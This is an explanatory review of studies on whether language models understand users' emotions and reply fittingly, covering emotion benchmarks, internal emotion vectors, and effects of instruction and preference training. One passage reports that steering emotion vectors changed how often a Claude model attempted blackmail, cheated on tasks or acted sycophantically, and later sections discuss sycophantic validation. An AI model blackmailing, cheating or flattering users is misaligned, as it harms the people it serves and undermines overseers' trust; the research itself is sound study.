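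The models did only slightly worse than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.015) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.030) were close to chance, while Grok 4, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-5.4 scored between −0.125 and −0.135, which corresponds to getting about 56% of pairs wrong. One of the three replies was the participant's own, so if participants tended to prefer their own replies, a model could do badly just by favouring more polished text.

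### How far to trust AttuneBench

The sample is small and uneven. Three of the eleven participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, and one supplied only two. Most conversations lasted five or six turns, and 119 of them were with the same older chatbot, GPT-4o mini. The main ranking holds despite some of these problems. One of the two Claude Opus models was best at predicting preferences for seven of the eleven participants, and the models' order was similar whichever chatbot the participant had talked to.

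The human baseline comes from only three people, who read seven of the conversations and attempted the same prediction tasks as the models. Their F1 on emotion words was 0.168–0.192, a little above the best model's 0.141 on the full set, so the models' low scores partly reflect how hard it is for anyone to guess which words a stranger will choose. In predicting preferences, the three people scored 50%, 63% and 72%, and they often disagreed with each other. Models did much better than the three people at identifying what participants had wanted from the conversation, such as advice or a chance to vent. The best model scored 0.71 on the full set and the people scored 0.07–0.19, although they may have scored low simply because they ticked too few boxes.

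By chance, one of the three annotators had also been a participant, and one of the seven conversations was their own. Weeks later, they matched their original preferences in only 60% of pairs and gave a different rating of how well the chatbot had met their needs. The exact figure means little because it comes from a single conversation. But if people can't reliably reproduce their own answers, no model could score close to 100%, and Opus 4.7's 64.6% may be closer to the practical limit than it looks.

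### Explanations for the gap

One possible explanation is that models have learned to recognise the kind of answer that scores well on emotional tests, such as talking openly or seeing the positive side. A model could choose such an answer without taking much account of the person. The social dilemmas in FACET are a partial check on this, because they are new, though their multiple-choice format is similar. The nine models scored 57–70% on them, below the 81% that older models scored on the established tests.

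Familiarity could account for some of that difference, but so could harder questions or a weaker answer key. In one dilemma, a bride asks the best man whether he has noticed anything unusual about the groom, who behaved promiscuously at his bachelor party. FACET's correct answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. Telling her to talk to the groom is scored as wrong, though plenty of sensible people would do that. ChatGPT-4 can also write usable new test items, which is evidence against models having only memorised answers. Familiarity probably inflates the scores somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

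Another explanation is that test questions are about the average person, while a conversation involves a particular one. Most people would be relieved if an unpleasant boss left, but Alfonso might be sad because he was hoping to win her approval. This explanation fits the AttuneBench results well, since strangers did only slightly better than the models. In a smaller run of 25 conversations per model, Lubrano and colleagues gave the models participants' psychological profiles and their mood before the conversation, but most models' overall scores did not improve. Personality questionnaires may provide the wrong sort of information, since they don't cover details such as how the user's sister usually reacts to good news.

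However, differences between individuals can't explain FACET's results. Its judge applied general criteria rather than any particular user's preferences, yet GPT-5 still did much worse in dialogue than on the questions. GPT-5 more likely had knowledge that it didn't use in dialogue. Its performance when tested as a judge is good evidence for this. It agreed with the experts about which replies were better more closely than any other candidate judge, including Kimi K2, but the replies it wrote nearly always lost to Kimi K2's.

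GPT-5 may still be able to write such replies. As a judge, it was instructed to value brevity and look for the specific hurt, using detailed criteria and examples from psychologists. When it wrote its own replies, it seems to have fallen back on its usual style, which Lv and colleagues suspect preference training encouraged. A simple test would be to give GPT-5 the judging criteria before it writes. If its rating rose sharply, the gap would be mainly habit, and developers could fix much of it with instructions. If its rating barely changed, recognising a good reply and writing one would look like different skills.

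AttuneBench also provides evidence that understanding a feeling and knowing what to do about it are separate. Across 2,200 model readings of conversations, the partial-credit emotion score had a correlation of −0.04 with accuracy in predicting which replies people would prefer. In the 40 conversations that left participants feeling worse, models tracked emotion least accurately but predicted preferences most accurately. Perhaps upset people have clearer preferences, so a model can tell they want to be heard without knowing whether they are ashamed or scared.

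Noisy measurements would also produce low correlations, so this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Random error shrinks a correlation according to the formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the true correlation were 0.5 and both measures had a reliability of only 0.3, we would observe a correlation of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. That should still be detectable in 2,200 readings, even though they aren't fully independent, because eleven models read each conversation. Noise alone could therefore easily hide a modest relationship, but probably not a strong one.

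Some of the measures may also not measure what their names suggest. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best model at predicting which replies participants preferred and the worst at predicting their yes-or-no answers about what they wanted. Both tasks are supposed to show whether a model knows what the person wants, so at least one of them must depend heavily on something else. When Lubrano and colleagues asked the models what had felt wrong in the less successful conversations, Sonnet 4.6 got every answer wrong and Opus 4.7 almost every one. The older Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did better. Such near-total failure looks more like a problem with the format of the answers than a complete inability to recognize other people's complaints.

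None of these studies gave a model the written tests and also had people talk to it, label their own feelings during the conversation, and rate its replies. The Sentient Benchmark tests a model in a whole conversation, but the user is simulated, and another language model generates the user's feelings. A study with real people could test several explanations at once. Researchers could give half of the participants a model with FACET's criteria in its instructions and the other half the same model without them. They could also ask a sample of participants to repeat their ratings a week later to see how consistent the ratings are.

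## What does pretraining teach a model about emotion, and what does it leave out?

If a model has more knowledge of emotion than it uses in conversation, its training must have provided that knowledge without teaching the model to apply it. Pretraining is the obvious place to look for the cause, because it supplies most of a model's knowledge but trains the model only to predict text.

### Why predicting text might require knowing about feelings

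Pretraining should favour models that represent feelings, even if nobody labels the emotions in the text, because feelings help predict what people write and do. If a woman in a novel says "Anyway, it's fine" after her sister has failed to call about her promotion, a model will predict the next page better by representing her as hurt, since a hurt woman is more likely to change the subject or snap at her husband than to celebrate. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument with a frustrated customer, who writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character, who makes different choices from a calm one.

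However, this shows only that representing emotion would help a model predict text. A model might get much of the benefit from shortcuts, such as learning that "tears" often follows "funeral". It also has no incentive to represent a feeling that doesn't affect what anyone writes. Researchers have to look inside models to find out what they learn.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. We can treat each list as a vector, or a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, looked for directions that correspond to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

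They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write twelve short stories for each word on each of 100 topics, making 205,200 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The researchers then recorded the model's activations on each story, averaging from the 50th token onward, when the emotion should be apparent. The vector for sadness, for example, is:

average activation on "sad" stories − average activation across all the emotions

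The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the main patterns in the model's activations on unemotional dialogues, since those patterns don't reflect emotion. They could then measure how far the activation at any token in a new text pointed in the direction of "sad" or "proud".

Similar emotions had similar vectors. The direction along which the vectors varied most correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, across the 45 emotions that an older study had rated. The next direction correlated with arousal ratings at 0.66. The model's emotion concepts are therefore arranged roughly like Russell's circle. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and treat it as a check that the vectors are sensible.

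A more demanding test kept the wording almost constant and changed one number. In the message, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector's activity in the later layers was higher at a dose of 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, which is good evidence that the model combines the number with the rest of the message. But the user was cheerful in both versions, so the vector reflected the danger of the situation and not the user's mood. A strong reading on a person's message therefore doesn't always mean that they feel that emotion.

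The model also represents the user's emotion separately from the emotion of its own reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different tone, such as one from a user who has put their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. Emotion readings at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with readings at the last token before the reply. The later readings also predicted the reply's emotional tone better (0.87, against 0.59 for the earlier ones). According to Zare's summary of the study, the model has distinct representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. A model needs something like this to keep track of a user's hurt while replying calmly.

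To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers offered the model pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo ratings. They then added emotion vectors to the model's activations as it processed half of the activities, a technique called steering. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. If the model had originally chosen an activity half the time against a given alternative, the standard Elo formula implies that it would now choose that activity about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Steering also changed how often the model showed sycophancy, attempted blackmail and cheated on tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply that the model feels anything.

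These experiments show that the vectors influence what the model does. But they mostly concern the assistant's own choices, so they are weaker evidence that the model uses its estimate of a user's feelings to write a more fitting reply.

The vectors are also local. At each token, they reflect the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase, rather than continuously tracking how anyone feels. In one experiment, a user says their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" vector's activation was slightly lower throughout the party description after "hard" than after "good", and the difference became pronounced just before the reply.

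The model can recover earlier emotions through attention, which lets it draw on its activations at previous tokens. Emotion tracking in a language model may therefore be more like rereading a conversation than updating a score after every message. When the user writes "Anyway, it's fine", the hurt from the message about the sister is still available, but it affects the response only if the model draws on that message.

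### How much was there before post-training?

Anthropic extracted the vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), so they could have come from either stage. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore measured the same vectors in its base model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports that the two versions' activation patterns had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral scenarios and 0.67 on challenging ones. Post-training thus kept most of the pattern but changed how strongly some emotions were active, especially in difficult conversations. The changes were larger in the middle and later layers than in the early ones.

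This comparison used vectors from the post-trained model for both versions, which assumes that the directions are the same in both. Hollowell tested this more directly by extracting vectors from a base model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found the same broad arrangement. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) then compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. The table gives the correlations with human ratings.

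| Model | Valence, base | Valence, tuned | Arousal, base | Arousal, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0.81 | – | 0.66 |

Tuning barely changed the similarities between pairs of emotions at any model size (agreement before and after was above 0.99, where 1 is identical). Valence matched human ratings slightly better after tuning and arousal slightly worse, but both changes were smaller than the thresholds Hollowell had set in advance. The worse match for arousal would be unwelcome if it held up, because arousal helps distinguish a desperate user from a gloomy one. However, the arousal results also depend on which emotions are in the analysis.

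Zhang and Zhong (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*. They trained small classifiers called probes to read emotions from the activations of Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, using about 400,000 real, rewritten and generated Reddit comments. Random guessing among the seven categories would be right 14% of the time. Probes on the final layer of the pretrained models were right 69–76% of the time. Probes on the tuned models, which were given the comments in chat format, were right 72–81% of the time.

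Zhang and Zhong conclude that tuning sharpens a model's representation of emotion, but no model gained more than five percentage points. When they gave the tuned Llama models plain text without the chat format, all three did slightly worse than their pretrained versions. Another language model labelled the comments, so the scores measure agreement with that model, not with the people who wrote the comments.

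When they asked the smallest Qwen3 model to name the emotion in a comment, it was right 51% of the time, although a probe could read the answer from its activations 72% of the time. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 79% and 81%. Small models seem to hold information about emotion that they don't express when asked, while larger ones express nearly all of it. But naming the emotion in a comment is much easier than using it to write a reply.

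Hollowell found less benefit from size. A simple classifier picked the right emotion out of 171 about equally well in all the Gemma models, although the larger ones spread the differences between emotions over more directions. Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the biggest from scratch, so any difference might come from the training method. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) has a similar limitation because its seven models differ in architecture and training as well as size.

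Few studies test base models on emotional tasks beyond recognition, though EICAP compares base and instruction-tuned models. The base models in the experiments by Hollowell and by Zhang and Zhong are all much smaller than today's best models. None of this research varied the pretraining text, which would be the most direct way to find out what it teaches. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, leave novels and advice forums out of one model's text, and compare how well each follows a conversation.

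### Could word associations explain the findings?

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for some of the evidence. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". If averaging the vectors of a story's words is enough to identify its emotion, finding that emotion in a language model's activations doesn't show that the model has a concept of it.

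Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about twelve emotions that another researcher had generated with a small Qwen model and the same instructions. For each story, he averaged the static vectors of all its words, ignoring their order. On new topics, this method identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% by guessing. Directions built only from the static vectors for the twelve emotion words identified it 28–33% of the time.

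Banning the name of the emotion therefore removes less information than it seems to. In one of Anthropic's stories about desperation, a man has lost his job, his wife has left and he faces arrest. Many of the words in such a story tend to occur near "desperate" in other texts. Barenholtz also tested real Reddit comments, and removing every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym hardly reduced accuracy.

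This challenge succeeds against part of the evidence. Decoding emotions, even on new topics and without emotion words, does not by itself show that a model understands them in a way that a word list could not. Hollowell's results support this for valence, since the vectors that Gemma 2 27B assigns to words before its first layer runs already produced a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, against 0.72 deeper in the network. For arousal, however, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.67, so the model's layers seem to supply most of the information about arousal.

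Barenholtz explicitly leaves two of Anthropic's findings unchallenged. Averaged word vectors cannot be used to test the scenarios in which only a quantity changes, such as the Tylenol dose, and they produce no behaviour to steer. The finding that the user's emotion is represented separately from the assistant's probably holds too, because an average of all the words in a conversation doesn't record who feels what. The anniversary experiment is more open to challenge, since a running average of the words so far would also carry "hard" forward into the description of the party.

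There is also no direct comparison of static vectors and a language model on the emotion stories. The closest is Barenholtz's test on sentences about pain, which measured the probability that a painful sentence scores higher than a painless one. That probability was 0.85–0.88 for static vectors and 0.91–1.00 for language models. Language models have an advantage, but a much smaller one than a reader would infer from their published scores alone.

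The challenge barely weakens the claim that pretraining teaches something about emotion. Static vectors are also learned from large amounts of text, so their success is more evidence that ordinary writing contains a lot of information about feelings. The main doubt is how deeply a model understands emotion, since it can learn that funerals go with grief without being able to work out why a particular user who has just been promoted sounds flat.

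### Likely replies and fitting replies

Even a deep knowledge of emotion would not make a pretrained model reply well, because pretraining rewards likely text and not text that leaves the reader better off. Suppose that only 5% of human replies to a distressed message are fitting (an invented figure). If the model gives fitting replies a total probability of *q*, its average penalty in training, counting only whether a reply is fitting, is:

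−0.05 × ln(*q*) − 0.95 × ln(1 − *q*)

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.20, when *q*, the model's probability of giving a fitting reply, is 0.05. A model that gave fitting replies half the time would have a penalty of 0.69, so training would push that rate down towards 5%. A perfect imitator therefore gives a fitting reply 5% of the time, regardless of what it has learned about emotion.

This argument seems right about what a model does by default, but the model may have learned more than its default replies show. The 5% is an average over all kinds of writers. If the text makes it clear that a trained counsellor is replying, and 60% of counsellors' replies are fitting, the model will give a fitting reply 60% of the time by imitating them. It can do this only if it has learned how counsellors respond to different people.

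A developer can also get good replies from the imitator by sampling several and picking out a good one. If 5% of its replies are fitting, the chance that at least one in a sample of 20 is fitting is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Someone or something still has to recognise the fitting reply, which is roughly the job of preference training. The argument is therefore a strong reason to train a model further, but it does little to show that pretraining taught the model nothing useful.

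Imitation creates another problem in longer conversations. Someone who misreads a friend's first message will often misread the second. A model that imitated people perfectly would reproduce this tendency, so after one clumsy reply it would be more likely to write another.

Pretraining text rarely shows how a reply affected the person who received it. Someone who posts about a break-up may answer "thanks" or never return, and either way, readers don't learn how they felt a week later. Even when the outcome appears, pretraining only teaches the model to predict it. A model could learn which remarks make grieving people feel worse and still produce those remarks as often as people do.

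### What people leave out of their writing

Another argument is that writers seldom state their feelings or their appraisals. Someone who is hurt may write "it's fine" and never mention the subject again, so the text contains nothing to correct a model that takes the words literally.

This claim is too strong for feelings in general. Barenholtz's results on Reddit show that feelings leave traces in the rest of the text even when nobody names them. Causes often appear in the text too. In the RECCON dialogues, annotators found a stated cause for all but about 5% of emotional utterances. But these datasets can include only emotions that somebody noticed, so we can learn little from them about feelings that writers hide successfully, which are the ones at issue in the conversation about the sister.

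The argument is more convincing for appraisals. The models tested in CAREBench were good at judging whether an event mattered to someone and worst at judging accountability, control and certainty. This may be because people usually write about what matters to them but often leave out whom they blame or how sure they are. But those questions may also just be harder, so the pattern is weak evidence at best.

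Novelists often report their characters' private thoughts, and public text also contains many first-person accounts. This counts against the argument that stories describe emotion from the outside, while a chatbot has to deal with people who speak for themselves. Evidence from inside models also counts against it, since Anthropic derived its emotion vectors from stories about characters, but the expected vectors became active when users described their own lives.

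Stories may make emotions too easy to read. An author usually wants the reader to notice that a character is hurt, so the text contains clues that a user hiding the same feeling would try to leave out. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that vectors drawn from stories may be biased towards stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion. Their twelve test messages didn't name the target emotion, but several made it obvious with phrases such as "I feel terrible" and "I want to scream", and none was as guarded as "Anyway, it's fine".

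Hollowell found a similar weakness when running the Gemma vectors on ordinary documents and chats. The vectors for sixteen kinds of fear responded most strongly to many of the same passages, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20. Hollowell says the group acts like "a single racing-heart detector". Such a detector would help with a user who describes a panic attack but not with one who is quietly dreading a phone call.

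The last argument is that long supportive conversations are rare in public text. This is probably true, because therapy sessions and talks between friends are private. But outsiders can't check what most developers use for training. Novels follow relationships for years, but they usually skip the dull exchanges in which one person gradually works out what is troubling the other.

Zhang and Zhong found that the emotional tone of an opening remained detectable in a model's activations for hundreds of tokens. That is a few paragraphs, far shorter than a conversation that someone resumes three weeks later. Attention lets a model retrieve a feeling expressed much earlier, but the model must also have learned to recognize when that feeling is relevant again. If the training text contains few examples of this, tracking emotion over long periods is the ability that pretraining is most likely to leave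 weak. Researchers could test this by adding such examples to the pretraining text.

### Whose emotions does the text contain?

Pretraining on public writing teaches a model the emotions of people who write in public. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested 36 models from the era of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all now obsolete. The models wrote tweets about Covid-19 and abortion, and the researchers used a classifier to compare the emotions in these tweets with those in real tweets by American liberals and conservatives. Nearly every model differed more from each group than the two groups differed from each other.

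All the models were closer to liberals on Covid-19 but showed no reliable leaning on abortion. He et al. suggest that much of the training text about Covid-19 came from social media, where liberals were more prominent, whereas the abortion debate is much older and appears in many other places. This is plausible, but they did not examine the training text.

They also infer that base models seem unable to learn about emotion in pretraining. This doesn't follow, because they measured the emotions that models expressed, and a model can recognise anger without writing angry tweets. One prompt for base models began "In a tweet about" the topic and continued "it's said that", which could easily lead to a calm summary. The problem was also not limited to base models. GPT-3.5, which had further training, matched people less well than the base models did, and its tweets about mask rules had much less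 anger and disgust and much more optimism than real ones.

When He and colleagues asked tuned models to write as conservatives, the models' tweets became more negative and often closer to those of both liberals and conservatives. So the models could express more anger than they did by default, just as the perfect imitator can write more fitting replies when it imitates a counsellor. But the models still leaned towards liberals on Covid-19 despite the instructions.

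In USC Viterbi's *Not Feeling It* (2024), an article about the research, He warns that such a bias could affect which posts an AI moderator flags or suppresses. A supportive chatbot could make a similar mistake in a private conversation. If people in the user's family show hurt by becoming very polite, and few people have written about families like that, the model may well interpret the politeness as contentment.

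## Does ordinary instruction tuning supply what is missing?

If pretraining leaves a model with knowledge about feelings that it doesn't apply, instruction tuning on many example conversations might teach it to apply that knowledge, even if few of the conversations are about feelings. Nazar and Asgari (2025) tested this fairly directly in *EICAP*. They built a benchmark for tracking, cause inference, appraisal and appropriate replies, then checked whether more instruction tuning raised a model's score.

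### What EICAP tests

Their taxonomy arranges emotional skills in layers. The foundation layer covers recognising signs of emotion, including idioms and sarcasm, and responding politely. The dimensional layer covers valence, arousal, mixed feelings and whether a feeling is getting better or worse. The appraisal layer adds causes, memory of earlier turns, cultural sensitivity and signs of escalating distress. The top layer covers social norms, values and conflicts between people. The text describes four layers, but the diagram shows five because it separates values from social skills. The abstract gives both numbers.

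The appraisal layer covers more than what psychologists call appraisal, since it also includes cause inference and some emotion tracking. We therefore can't tell from a higher score on this layer which of these abilities improved.

Nazar and Asgari built the benchmark from 53 scenarios, about one for each skill in the taxonomy. GPT-4o-mini turned them into dialogues with two user messages and wrote six replies to each message: three good ones and three that sound supportive but subtly break a rule of the taxonomy. Human annotators checked the results. Each test question sets one good reply against the three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

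Nazar and Asgari report that 53 two-turn dialogues gave 1,058 items, but 53 × 2 is only 106. About ten dialogues per scenario would explain the difference, so the description probably leaves out a step. Both this error and the confusion about layers are in the version they posted on 8 August 2025.

The models don't write anything in this test. For each candidate reply, the testing program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens:

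score = log P(first token) + log P(second token) + … + log P(last token)

The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This method works for base models, which may not follow an instruction to choose an answer. However, it measures which reply is most likely under the model, which may not be the one the model would rate as best.

Length also affects the score. A reply of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each scores 20 × ln(0.5) ≈ −13.9. A reply of 30 tokens at 0.55 each scores 30 × ln(0.55) ≈ −17.9, so it ranks lower even though each token is more predictable. The published formula doesn't correct for length.

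Nazar and Asgari tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), all from 2024. Qwen2.5 did best, so they used it for the training experiment. Even the best versions had trouble with fine judgments of valence and with cultural sensitivity.

### One gain and six losses

They trained both versions of Qwen2.5 on UltraChat, a large collection of synthetic conversations on a wide range of topics. It has 200,000 conversations in English, and the Arabic translation they used has 191,607. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights *W* alone and learns a correction to them:

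new weights = *W* + *α* × *B* × *A*

Suppose *W* is a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. With this experiment's setting, *B* would have 4,000 rows and 8 columns and *A* would have 8 rows and 4,000 columns, so training would adjust only 64,000 numbers. Training therefore takes little compute, but this limits how much the model can change. The fixed number *α* scales the correction.

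The table lists every statistically significant change in accuracy.

| Version trained | Language of UltraChat | Test questions | Change (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Arabic | Arabic, appraisal | +2.50 | 1.11 to 4.17 |
| Base | English | Arabic, foundation | −1.29 | −1.83 to −0.81 |
| Base | English | English, foundation | −1.45 | −2.15 to −0.81 |
| Instruction-tuned | Arabic | Arabic, foundation | −1.94 | −2.58 to −1.34 |
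| Instruction-tuned | English | Arabic, foundation | −1.94 | −2.58 to −1.34 |
| Instruction-tuned | Arabic | English, foundation | −2.90 | −3.76 to −2.11 |
| Instruction-tuned | English | English, foundation | −0.81 | −1.24 to −0.43 |

The one gain probably rests on very few answers. The smallest number of questions that fits all three figures in the first row is 360, and a 2.5-point gain on 360 questions is nine more correct answers. Three questions share each user message and its bad replies, so those nine could come from as few as three messages. If the analysis treated the questions as independent, as its description suggests, the interval is also too narrow.

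Nazar and Asgari credit the gain to features of the Arabic text, such as verb endings and idioms that convey a speaker's attitude. They didn't test this explanation, and the gain might not appear in a second training run with a different random seed.

The losses in the last four rows are harder to interpret, because Nazar and Asgari compared the instruction-tuned model after UltraChat with the original base model. Each figure is therefore the sum of two changes:

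(instruction-tuned − base) + (instruction-tuned after UltraChat − instruction-tuned)

These figures can't establish Nazar and Asgari's conclusion that the extra training disrupted the instruction-tuned model. The table would show the same −1.94 if Qwen's own instruction tuning had lowered the score by 2.5 points and UltraChat had then raised it by 0.56. Two of the rows are also identical, including the ends of their intervals, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

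### What the experiment leaves open

Nazar and Asgari claim far too much when they say their findings highlight the limitations of existing pretraining and instruction tuning. They never varied the pretraining, so their experiment can't show what a different body of text would have taught the model. They varied the instruction tuning only by adding UltraChat, which they acknowledge has little emotional content. A model that learned nothing about emotion from UltraChat might still learn a lot from conversations about emotion.

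LoRA allows only a small correction to the model's weights, which may have been another obstacle, as they also mention. Other researchers have trained models from the same Qwen family with reinforcement learning, so a disappointing result with LoRA and UltraChat does not show the limit of what these models can learn.

Comparing the released base and instruction-tuned models addresses the question more directly in some ways, because the tuned versions had their developers' full post-training. But post-training usually includes preference training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning either. EICAP does support the modest claim that training a small model on more general conversation does little to make it favour emotionally better replies.

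### The same data in another model

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, had already trained a different model, Mistral 7B, on a filtered version of UltraChat. They examined the text it generated, which is closer to real use than comparing the probabilities of prepared replies.

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 emotional support conversations between people. At each of the supporter's turns, a model read the conversation so far and wrote the next message. They then counted "grounding acts", the moves by which people check that they understand each other. These were clarifying questions, follow-up questions and messages that only acknowledged what the other person had said.

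In one conversation, someone who is leaving for a new job is sad because their friends at work are upset about it. The human supporter says this must be awkward and asks whether they are happy about the new position. GPT-3.5 replies that it understands why they feel down, then offers reassurance without asking how they feel about the job.

In the table, κ measures how closely the turns where a model used an act match those where the human supporter used it. The κ for people comes from comparing human supporters with each other.

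| | Follow-up questions (% of messages) | κ | Acknowledgements (% of messages) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 0.36 | 12.9 | 0.30 |
| Mistral after UltraChat | 20.0 | 0.18 | 12.1 | 0.27 |
| The same model after preference training | 16.0 | 0.15 | 19.1 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 told to ask and acknowledge | 42.3 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 0.05 |

More training on UltraChat did not detectably change how closely the model's grounding acts matched people's. This agrees with EICAP, but EICAP also used UltraChat, so both results share that dataset's weaknesses. Preference training then reduced the match for all three acts, and longer training reduced it further.

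After preference training, Mistral acknowledged people more often than human supporters did, but less often at the moments when a human supporter would have. This is a small example of a model learning to sound empathetic without learning to empathize. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a supporter could reasonably acknowledge someone at a different point, and these models are now several years old.

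### How training data can teach the manner alone

Newer experiments show that models acquire much of this manner during instruction tuning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) studied three small models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They gave each copy about 3,000 requests for personal advice, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply emotionally validated the user. The table shows the percentage of replies that did.

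| Model | Base model | Base model, coherent replies only | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 26.4 | 47.1 | 83.9 | 89.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.9 | 43.9 | 64.9 | 61.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 22.0 | 36.9 | 80.0 | 75.5 |

People who answered the same questions validated the user only 19.3% of the time. The jump at instruction tuning is partly an artefact, because base models often produce rambling or broken text. It is still large, at 37 points for OLMo 3, when we count only coherent replies.

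More validation is not necessarily worse. *FIGS* (2026) points out that this measure flags any acknowledgement of a user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. It therefore measures manner fairly well but sycophancy poorly. The experiment doesn't show whether the models' understanding improved at the same time.

The change may be partly because models write much of the data. *REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated conversations with real ones, in which ten young Americans each chatted with two partners for up to 21 days. GPT-4o-mini then scored their messages for empathy, giving 0 to 2 points each for expressing concern, showing understanding and exploring the other person's experience.

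The simulated speakers showed more empathy on average, but they showed a narrower range of emotions and differed less from each other. Lee and colleagues give the example of someone stressed about a job interview that later goes badly. In the simulated version, the person remains hopeful and the friend praises their positive attitude, while in the real-world version the person is miserable and the friend just says that it sucks.

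Lee and colleagues call the empathy "excessive," but that depends on the comparison. One real speaker averaged 0.87 out of 6 and another 3.53, so some people are quite effusive too. The chats were also between new acquaintances, who need less comfort than someone seeking support. Lee and colleagues didn't train a model on the simulated conversations, so their study shows what such data can look like but doesn't test how it affects a model.

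Developers can also pass this style on deliberately. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a small model on pairs of replies to the same person. When a human reply scored 1 or 2 for empathy and a language model's reply scored 3, the model's reply became the "chosen" example and the human one the "rejected" example. If effusive phrasing raises the scores, a small model trained this way will learn it.

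Instruction tuning may add to the problem because it trains the model to predict every token of the example answer, and most tokens in a comforting reply don't depend on a correct reading of the person. To take invented numbers, suppose only 5 of a reply's 150 tokens depend on that reading, such as those that mention the sister's silence. A model could then predict 97% of the tokens well without working out what is wrong. The other 5 would produce large corrections in training, so the model would still learn substance, but more slowly.

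Lee and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on one person's real chats. Its choice of whether to ask a follow-up or clarifying question matched the person's 62% of the time, up from 40%, and its empathy scores moved closer to the person's own. But the model didn't imitate the person any better when given more of the conversation. They conclude that it learned the speaker's style but not how to use the context. Each person supplied only one conversation for training, so the model might have learned more from a larger collection.

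Instruction data also encourages a habit of offering solutions. Shaikh and colleagues found that the assistant asked a question in only 11.8% of UltraChat's conversations. A model trained on such data learns to answer straight away, even when the problem is still unclear. Lv and colleagues call this "solution-output mode". One of their examples is GPT-5's list of options for the woman whose husband forgot their anniversary.

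Rating replies one at a time makes this worse. A question such as "Is there anyone you'd like to thank by name?" is useful mainly because of what the user says next, and a rater who is shown a single reply doesn't see that. In UltraFeedback, the preference data that Shaikh and colleagues used, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Those preferences are synthetic, but Shaikh and colleagues also found that agreement with human supporters fell by about 40% in models trained on human feedback.

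### Is preference training to blame?

Lv and colleagues suspect that preference training produces empathetic phrasing without reasoning, which they call "stochastic empathy." They found that models relying on stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" got lower ratings in dialogue, though their instructions to the judge partly built in this link. Their explanation is still a conjecture, and separate tests are needed to show whether the phrasing lacks reasoning and whether preference training causes it.

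Some preference data rewards empathetic phrasing, consistent with the claim that preference training encourages it. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets and found significantly more emotional validation in the preferred replies. But results from Yang and colleagues suggest that models usually learn to validate before preference training. Validation in reply to advice questions rose by 5.6 points during OLMo 3's preference training and fell slightly in the other two models. Preference training can still increase validation, which rose by 13.6 points in OLMo 3 on posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

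Preference training may also have an indirect effect that this experiment can't detect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preference-trained models generated a sizeable part of the instruction data. A new model could therefore pick up those models' habits during instruction tuning.

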